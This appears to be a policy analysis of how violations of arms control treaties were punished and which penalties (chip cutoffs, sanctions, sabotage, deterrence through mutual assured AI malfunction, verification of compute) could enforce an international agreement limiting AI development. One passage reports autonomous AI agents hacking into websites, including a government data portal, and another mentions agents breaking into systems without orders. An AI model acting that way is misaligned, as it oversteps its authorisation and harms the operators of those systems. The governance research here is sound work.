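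While Allied troops occupied western Germany, the Allies could also penalize violations easily by delaying a withdrawal, since the troops were already there. The troops were due to leave the Cologne area in January 1925 but stayed about a year longer because Germany had not met its disarmament obligations. The inspectors then went home, and the last troops left in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. Germany had been secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and the press had exposed some of this cooperation as early as 1926.

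In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested in April. In June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% the size of Britain's, well above the Versailles limits. On 7 March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland.

France had the larger army and a legal right to act. But its generals overestimated the German force and said a response would require general mobilisation. A French election was also only weeks away. Britain did not want to fight over German troops on German soil. The Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, declared that Germany had broken its treaties but imposed no penalty. According to his interpreter, Hitler later said that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched in. The French could not know that, but waiting was a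 military mistake because the German army was growing quickly and each later response would have been more dangerous.

### North Korea and the Nonproliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. Within months, the agency's chemical samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the agency demanded access to two waste sites in 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect.

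The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site in 1994. It could have destroyed the site easily, but North Korea could have responded by shelling Seoul. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, said sanctions played an important part in persuading North Korea to agree. The oil and reactors presumably mattered too.

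Few other members were eager to help. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members took little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members in Iraq, because a distant violator did not threaten them. North Korea also had no American protection to lose, unlike South Korea in the 1970s.

The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, and stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The Council tightened them repeatedly until 2017, by which time North Korea had tested six times. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

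### Iran and a deal that its main enforcer had left

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%, compared with the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors had access to Iran's declared nuclear sites but no routine access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman attribute the lack of routine access to a trade-off between transparency and security, because visits to bases could have revealed targets for a later attack by the United States.

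Iran was complying with the nuclear deal when the United States left it in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then openly broke them one after another. In July 2019 IAEA inspectors confirmed that it had exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Because the United States had imposed its main penalty before Iran broke the limits, it had less left to threaten and had shown that compliance would not protect Iran from sanctions.

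Any participant in the deal could report serious non-compliance, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them suspended. In August 2020 the United States tried to use this procedure. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that it had no right to do so because it had left the deal, and the attempt failed.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June by bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the 2015 nuclear deal, started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on 28 August, less than two months before their right to do so expired. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions suspended.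 A Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay also received four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

The restored UN sanctions on Iran included an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment and restrictions on missile work. The procedure for restoring them got around the veto, as its designers had intended. But Russia and China called the return of sanctions unlawful, and Iran was already under heavy American sanctions, so the extra pressure was limited. The sanctions also returned six years after the first violation and three months after the bombing.

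By late February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into all but one of its undamaged sites at least once, and into none of the bombed ones. Talks in Geneva ended without a deal on 26 February. The next day, the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The fighting eased in April. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

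In November 2026 nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to its 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Before June 2025, inspectors had been in Iranian facilities nearly every day (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Iran now says they may not return to the damaged sites until the war is permanently over and its other conditions are met. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that the agency had seen no sign of repairs at those sites (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). But the agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it has never inspected.

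Force may have set back Iran's programme by years, but it also ended most of the monitoring that could confirm this. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* quotes Grossi as saying that he cannot report on whether Iran is obeying the Security Council's resolutions. American officials seem content to continue the pressure without a deal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that economic pain had made further military action unnecessary (JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*). The body of clerics that chooses Iran's supreme leader has urged the government to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *AP*.

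Iran's refusal is partly an example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Both attacks came within a day of an IAEA finding, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. Iran's deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency wanted to see the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons had worked. The accusation may be self-serving, since Iran would also refuse access if it were hiding uranium. But other governments may hesitate to admit inspectors after seeing what happened to Iran.

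### What separates the cases

The table gives the main facts for each case. The times are approximate.

| Agreement | What it banned | How and when others learned of the breach | Who could respond | What they did | Time to respond | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Warships above agreed sizes and totals | Japan announced its exit, December 1934 | United States, Britain | Built larger fleets | 3½ years until Congress exceeded treaty size | Arms race, then war in 1941 |
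| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Early-warning radars in the interior | US satellites, 1983 | United States | Protested and held back START | 6 years until Moscow gave in | Soviet Union dismantled the radar |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km | US intelligence, raised with Russia in 2013 | United States and its allies | Talks, minor sanctions, withdrawal | 6 years until withdrawal | Both sides free to build |
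| New START, 2010 | More than 1,550 deployed warheads each | Russia openly refused inspections, August 2022 | United States | Withheld data and visas | 7 months until the first measure | Expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | A large army, an air force, troops in the Rhineland | Inspectors in the 1920s, Hitler's announcement in 1935 | France, Britain | Stayed longer in Cologne, later only protested | No forceful response before 1939 | Germany rearmed |
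| Nonproliferation Treaty (North Korea) | Nuclear weapons | IAEA samples, 1992 | United States, South Korea, Security Council | Negotiated a freeze, later imposed sanctions | 2 years until the freeze, 14 until UN sanctions | North Korea has nuclear weapons |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Enrichment above 3.67%, large stocks | IAEA inspectors, July 2019 | United States, Israel, European members | US sanctions, air strikes, return of UN sanctions | 6 years until strikes and UN sanctions | Deal defunct, uranium unaccounted for |

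Poor detection explains few of these outcomes. Russia hid its missile for some years, and North Korea's enrichment work stayed secret for a time, but in every case the other states knew of a breach long before the agreement failed or the violator gave in. Most of the delay came after they knew, while governments argued about the evidence, protected other negotiations or waited for allies, much as Iklé had expected. In the repeated game, the detection lag k includes this political delay, which in several of these cases was longer than the time needed to discover the violation.

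Most of the states that failed to respond were strong enough to do so. France could have sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and the United States could have bombed North Korea's reactor in 1994. They held back because they feared a wider war, and in the Korean case that fear was reasonable. Enforcement capacity requires willingness as well as forces, so these states lacked it. A violator that can hurt the enforcing state or its allies may be safe from punishment long before it has a decisive lead.

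Matching the violations was enough to protect the injured side in the missile cases. Neither Russian violation gave Russia an advantage that the United States could not offset, so Washington could safely respond slowly. But matching did not restore either treaty, and in the naval case it came so late that the delay encouraged an attack. Only in the Soviet radar case did the violator undo its breach. There the United States offered the Soviet leadership something it wanted, but withheld it until the radar was gone. The 1994 freeze worked in a similar way for eight years.

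Iran differs from the others because its most powerful opponent had left the deal before Iran broke it. The United States could still impose sanctions and drop bombs, but it could no longer use the deal's own procedure, and its promises of relief in return for compliance had little credibility. Even by generous counts, sanctions seldom reverse a policy, and they are less likely to do so if the target expects them to continue whatever it does. The European members stayed in the deal and so kept their legal right to respond, but they had far less power than the United States to hurt or reward Iran.

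### Limits that held without punishment

These cases can also support the opposite conclusion, that arms limits last as long as both sides benefit from them and that punishment matters little. The naval limits held for more than a decade. Russia complied with the INF Treaty for about 20 years. The New START limits survived the suspension of inspections because both governments said they would continue to respect the limits. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and Roberts infers that American presidents and senators did not think cheating was serious enough to make further agreements pointless.

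The historian James Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared that other powers could upset it and make war more likely. A state with that interest has a reason to keep an agreement even if its rival would not punish a small breach. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that the agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse, a claim that also does not depend on threatened penalties.

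A defender of the enforcement thesis can reply that either superpower could have resumed building if the other cheated. Enforcement and mutual interest both predict compliance as long as the rivals remain about equal, so the Cold War cases cannot show which one explains it. Cases in which one side lost the ability to respond would be more informative. The closest example here is Germany after 1930, which rearmed openly once the foreign troops and inspectors had gone. But its new government was determined to overturn the treaty, and mutual interest would not have restrained it either.

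These seven cases also cannot show how often states break arms agreements or how often punishment works. They are a small part of the roughly 225 agreements that Vaynman counts, and they are well known mainly because something went wrong. They leave out agreements that worked quietly for decades and violations that nobody discovered. A fairer test would start with a random sample from the full list.

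## Which penalties could be used against a state that breaks an AI agreement

No international agreement yet limits how capable an AI system a state may develop, so no government has had to punish a violation. The evidence on possible penalties comes from draft agreements, current disputes over computer chips, and the history of arms control.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

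Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September their officials held a first formal dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the next round for November, while the White House promised it "by November", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

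The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) gave the meeting's date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seems to be no public report that the meeting took place or produced any result.

The two presidents met in Shenzhen a week earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*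 (2026)).

Before the summit, Bessent said that the two countries would share methods for testing AI models and warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Public statements do not define an incident. They also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

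Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits AI development or carries a penalty. The channel resembles the launch notices that the United States and Russia still exchange, because neither side gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives an example. OpenAI has admitted that its autonomous AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

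A working channel could therefore prevent some false alarms under a later agreement. But in the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The most detailed draft agreement

The fullest proposal for such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American nonprofit that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of the executive council that governs it. Other powerful states could join the council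 later.

The draft limits the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would be free of both requirements.
- Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips together outside a monitored site.

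The ban would cover training some models that companies have already released. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, a group just small enough to escape monitoring, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in a common 16-bit number format, they would take about 15 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which training requires approval, and about four years to perform 10^24, the level at which it is banned.

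These limits would weaken if research continued, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. A government could violate the draft's terms with a small group of researchers and a few chips, as well as with a large data centre.

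Members would first refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement. If one of those states still worked towards superintelligence, or a member broke the agreement, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. After that, Scher and colleagues say, countries could turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. They leave the choice of means to the governments involved. This gives members flexibility, but they may have to negotiate their response during a crisis.

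If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, gives more detail about some of these steps. Its disputes procedure is meant to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions" against a suspected violator. These could include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

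Some of its rules would make a violation harder to excuse. Members would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so they would not have to prove intent. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could claim for years that its radar at Krasnoyarsk was for tracking objects in space. If the treaty's agency found that a declared training run broke the rules, it would have to give every member enough information to judge the case. That would help avoid misunderstandings between rivals who see different evidence.

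The same draft would let only members own or run AI chips without supervision if those chips could contribute to superintelligence. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. Members would have their own reasons to enforce the restriction, since chips sold to a non-member could end up in a project they feared. But a state could join to obtain chips and then break the rules, so the agreement would also need penalties for members.

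### Resuming one's own development

The simplest penalty is for a wronged state to stop complying too. If it still has its chips and researchers, it can restart training much faster than the United States could build warships in the 1930s. This penalty requires no vote, and the law of treaties may allow it after a material breach.

Retaliating with an open race brings back the danger the agreement was meant to remove. In the earlier arms example, a state got 0 if it complied alone and 1 if both cheated, so the victim gained by retaliating. Suppose instead that both governments share MIRI's fears and value an open race at −2 each. If the threat of a race were believed, it would deter any state with a discount factor of at least 0.29, compared with 0.5 before. But the victim would do better to keep complying alone, for a payoff of 0, than to join a race worth −2, so a violator that knew this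 could ignore the threat.

Game theorists call this situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The more a government fears advanced AI, the less credible its threat to build it becomes. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day face a version of this problem, in which they have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

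A limited response would be more credible. The victim could, for example, raise its own training limit by one step and lower it again when the violator returned to compliance. This would still deter only a state that expected to lose something from a renewed race, and a state that was well ahead might welcome one.

### Cutting off chips and the machines that make them

A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines TSMC uses to print the chips' finest features. A state that loses access to these companies cannot easily replace them.

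Cutting off a state's supply of chips takes effect slowly, because the chips it already owns keep working. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and has been buying 50,000 a year. Two years after a cutoff, it would have 100,000 instead of 200,000. Its rivals would have time to get further ahead, but the cutoff would not stop a training run that had already begun. Suppliers would also lose sales, and the target would have a reason to make its own chips.

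The United States already restricts China's supply of advanced chips, though it has no AI agreement to enforce. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, brought into force a rule intended to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power abroad (BIS (2026)). According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre that later starts to provide such access.

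The threshold equals about 758 H100s. At half their peak speed, that many chips would reach MIRI's 10^24 limit in about a month. Export controls would have to be much stricter than this rule, which BIS wrote for other purposes, to be the main means of enforcing such a limit.

The rule also requires licences for many advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS named these five countries because of the risk of diversion, but exempted transactions with qualifying American-owned companies there. BIS also tightened the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers. A country that depends on foreign chips can therefore lose access to them because of what its neighbours or customers might do.

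China is harder to threaten with the loss of American chips. Stan reports that in September 2026 the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not reaching the country. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build up their own supply, and that they were probably many years behind. He had a political interest in saying so. Trump said he would accept selling China no chips, but conceded that "they'll make them themselves".

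Independent figures on Chinese AI chip production are scarce. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 advanced chips that year. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, but that it had not yet made working chips. If such efforts succeed, a cutoff will become a weaker penalty each year.

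American restrictions on chip sales to China have also removed much of the threat of cutting them off. A penalty imposed before any violation cannot deter one, as the United States found with Iran. To regain leverage, it could offer to sell China better chips if China joins an AI agreement, and stop selling them if China breaks it. The United States did something similar, with success, over the Soviet radar, when it withheld a treaty that Moscow wanted. But chips would be a more dangerous reward, because China would keep those already delivered and could use them to break the agreement. The United States could reduce that risk by instead offering time on monitored chips in other countries, which it could cut off at once, but China would then have to trust the United States with some of its computing power.

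### Economic sanctions

The record suggests that sanctions seldom reverse a policy and that informal coalitions imposing them tend to break up. Whether sanctions would work against an AI project depends even more than usual on the size of the target's economy. A small trading country might give up its project to regain access to world markets, but a large economy can hurt the states that sanction it.

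The trade conflict of 2025 shows how quickly trade penalties can become hard to sustain. In April the United States raised its new tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own on American goods to 125%. In May the United States cut its tariffs to 30% and China cut its to 10%, both for ninety days. Both may have been willing to endure less in a dispute over trade than they would in one over weapons or AI. Still, each found the cost hard to bear after about a month, and a government that needs its rival's trade cannot easily promise to give it up for years.

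Sanctions also affect the AI project only indirectly. An AI laboratory needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, and a determined government can protect all of these while the rest of the country bears the losses. Visa bans and restrictions on hiring foreign researchers would cost less to impose and target the project more precisely, although they would do little harm to a state with many researchers of its own.

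### Sabotage and military strikes

Unlike the other penalties, sabotage and strikes can stop a project without persuading the state to give it up. They can therefore work against a state that is close to a decisive lead and no longer cares what happens to its trade. But they may fail, and the target may strike back.

A computer attack that became public in 2010 damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The United States and Israel were widely reported to be responsible, though neither admitted it. Iran replaced the machines and later enriched more uranium than before. Covert sabotage can thus delay a program at little risk, but a government that hides its part in an attack cannot easily explain which violation prompted it. The target may not even know whether the damage came from sabotage, an accident, or an autonomous AI agent that broke into its systems without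 orders.

Strikes are a clearer warning and can destroy more. Large data centres are hard to hide or move, but trained models and knowledge are easy to copy, so destroying a building may not end a project. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that Iraq responded with a secret and more determined weapons programme. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 ended most inspections there.

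The law restricts the use of force more than other penalties. A state may refuse to sell chips unless it has promised to sell them, but countermeasures may not involve force. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Parties to an AI agreement could consent in advance to some responses against themselves, but not on behalf of a state that never joined.

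### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

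Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate the others, and that if it lost control, all of them might suffer. Other states would therefore have a strong reason to act before the project succeeded. They could start with spying and covert sabotage and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have little to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to clarify how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and make their projects more open to one another.

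In the repeated game, sabotage lowers the chance that cheating produces a decisive lead. In the earlier example with a lead worth 10 and certain detection, retaliation deterred a patient state only if that chance was no more than 22%. At 30%, the state would cheat. If its rivals could stop four in ten such projects before they succeeded, the chance would fall to 18% and the state would comply.

Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may be unable to see how close a project is to superintelligence, especially if it advances through better algorithms instead of larger data centres. A government could then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI draft, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need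 clearer red lines that states would reach earlier.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubt that MAIM would bring stability similar to that of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first because of what it thinks a rival is about to achieve. According to Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), MAIM works only if China expects to lose its power should the United States build superintelligence, China is willing to sabotage the project, and the United States then backs down instead of escalating.

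Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that states do not need perfect information to deter one another, and that spies and hackers can learn a good deal about a project with many employees. Governments could also clarify their red lines over time. Much of their case is that the alternatives, such as an unrestrained race or a treaty with no means of enforcement, are worse.

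The comparative argument may be right, but it does not show that deterrence would work. MAIM also depends on governments being willing to act, and in the arms cases they often held back when they feared a wider war. It would be more convincing as a way to enforce an agreement that supplied the red lines and inspectors MAIM lacks on its own.

The threat of military strikes could also make inspections harder, because a list of sites to inspect would also be a list of targets. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would have members gather large groups of chips at declared sites, few enough for inspectors to monitor. It suggests that each site be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. A government that expected its rival to strike after a breach might refuse to declare its sites, much as Iran now keeps inspectors away from its damaged nuclear sites.

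### A small state, China and the United States as violators

A penalty that works against one violator may be nearly useless against another. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the evidence above.

| Penalty | Main cost or risk to the punisher | Speed | Against a small state | Against China | Against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | A renewed race | Fast | Strong if it cannot keep up | Strong if it expects to lose the race | Weak if it expects to win |
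| Cutting off chips and equipment | Lost sales | Slow | Strong | Moderate and probably declining | Weak unless its allies take part |
| Economic sanctions | Lost trade | Slow | Often strong | Costly for both sides | Costly for both sides |
| Sabotage | Retaliation, exposure | Fast if prepared | May delay a project | May delay a project, high risk | May delay a project, high risk |
| Military strikes | War | Fast | Possible unless a great power protects it | Risk of nuclear war | Risk of nuclear war |

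A small state that imported its chips would be the easiest to punish. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other possible developers into the agreement or suppress their projects. The joint pressure that the United States and the Soviet Union put on other states not to acquire nuclear weapons supports this, provided that both the United States and China take part. If one of them needed the violator as an ally, it might ignore the violation, as the United States did with Pakistan's nuclear program in the 1980s.

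Sometimes the violator would be a company rather than the government. The other states could first ask its government to shut the project down. If the government lacked the means to find or stop the project, they could help. If it refused, they would have good evidence that the government itself was now violating the agreement. Before anyone imposed a heavy penalty, the other states would thus have a way to tell whether the government was unable or unwilling to act.

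If China broke an AI agreement, the United States would have real but limited options. It could resume its own development, and Chan thinks Trump already believes the United States is ahead. It could also press its allies to stop their remaining sales of chipmaking equipment to China. But China is already under severe chip controls, and military strikes could lead to nuclear war.

The United States would be the hardest state to punish by withholding chips, because the companies that could cut it off are based in places that rely on its protection. Taiwan and South Korea gave up nuclear work in the 1970s because they needed that protection, and they would have the same reason not to enforce an AI agreement against the United States. The Netherlands, where the chipmaking equipment company ASML is based, is also an American ally, and ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts.

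China can also restrict supplies. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals, which manufacturers use in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. Some car factories outside China soon had to stop work. China announced much wider controls in October, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which the United States also made concessions. The episode shows that China can do economic harm that the United States takes seriously, but not that it could stop an AI project, because a shortage of magnets would not switch off existing data centres.

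### If one of the two main enforcers breaks the agreement

A council led by the United States and China would work best against other states. If its decisions required both to agree, either could block action against itself. The Security Council would have the same problem, since both can veto penalties there.

*If Anyone Builds It* proposes a larger, 15-member council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats, and the other ten members would be elected. A simple majority could order an inspection at short notice, and no member would have a veto, so the others could outvote the United States or China. But the violator could refuse to admit the inspectors, and the council would have no forces of its own.

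In practice, if the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would have to penalize it. The United States could threaten China with a renewed race and tighter controls, while China could threaten to restrict rare earth supplies and perhaps to commit sabotage. These threats would be less balanced than those of the Cold War, when each superpower could match the other's missiles. If the United States were ahead in AI, it might expect to do fairly well after the agreement collapsed, which would make it harder to deter.

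An AI agreement could borrow from the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran by letting supplies of chips, equipment and rare earths continue only while members regularly voted to renew them. A violator could not then veto the penalty. But a false accusation could also interrupt supplies, and the penalty would still depend on companies and governments outside the violator's control. China could withhold rare earths by itself, whereas a comparable cutoff of chips to the United States would need the help of governments that rely on the United States for their defence.

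## Whether a response could come before the violator gains a decisive lead

A penalty for breaking an AI agreement deters only if it takes effect before the violator has a decisive lead. Other states have to detect the violation, agree on a response and carry it out while the violator's project continues. In the arms cases, most of the delay was political. Under an AI agreement, detection could also be slow, because engineers have yet to build much of the equipment needed to verify compliance.

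### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could check where AI chips are, whether known chips are doing a large training run, and whether test results really come from the model in question. The simplest method is to send inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, states could start this almost immediately.

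Counting chips does not show what they are computing. Inspectors could ask a data centre to log its work, then repeat part of it on computers that both sides trust. They could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access.

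*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, and combining several would make cheating harder.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record their own activity | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable | States may not trust the manufacturer |
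| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Need development and testing | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters check that power use, for example, fits the declared work | Need development and testing | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Ready | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Ready | Staff may lie successfully |
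| National intelligence | Spies and hackers look for violations | In use | Third parties cannot easily check the evidence |

The methods that are ready depend on people, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well these methods work. Today, a determined state could probably get around the hardware that the more precise methods depend on.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. New security features inside chips would take several years to design and spread, while devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install.

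Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about such devices. They estimate that one version could take up to two years to design and test before anyone fitted it to existing chips. The shorter estimate is a best case for narrow-purpose devices. A complete system would also need a neutral data centre, where software could check each side's work without revealing it to the other. The broad agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both contributed to the Oxford Martin report.

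None of these estimates measures how long a violation would go undetected. Chips that report continuously could reveal a violation almost at once, while an audit of old logs might reveal it only after the training run had ended. Harack and colleagues also point out that governments may want verification to lag behind the activity it checks, to protect their secrets. That delay would give a violator more time before being detected.

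### Hidden chips and small experiments

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number needed for a violation falls. As a last resort, governments can shut down a monitored data centre or halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips, but they can't shut down a site they haven't found.

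The research group Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and identified facilities that house 15% of them. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments with spies and legal powers could find more.

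Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. States could also try hiding data centres in unusual places, such as underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines this proposal and notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether others could detect underwater data centres.

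If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A state planning to cheat would therefore do best to hide chips before it signed. Rivals might need to allow for a hidden stock from the first day, even if later monitoring worked perfectly.

Research is harder still to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But some of the most important innovations work differently at a large scale, so researchers have to test them on many more chips, which makes the research easier to detect.

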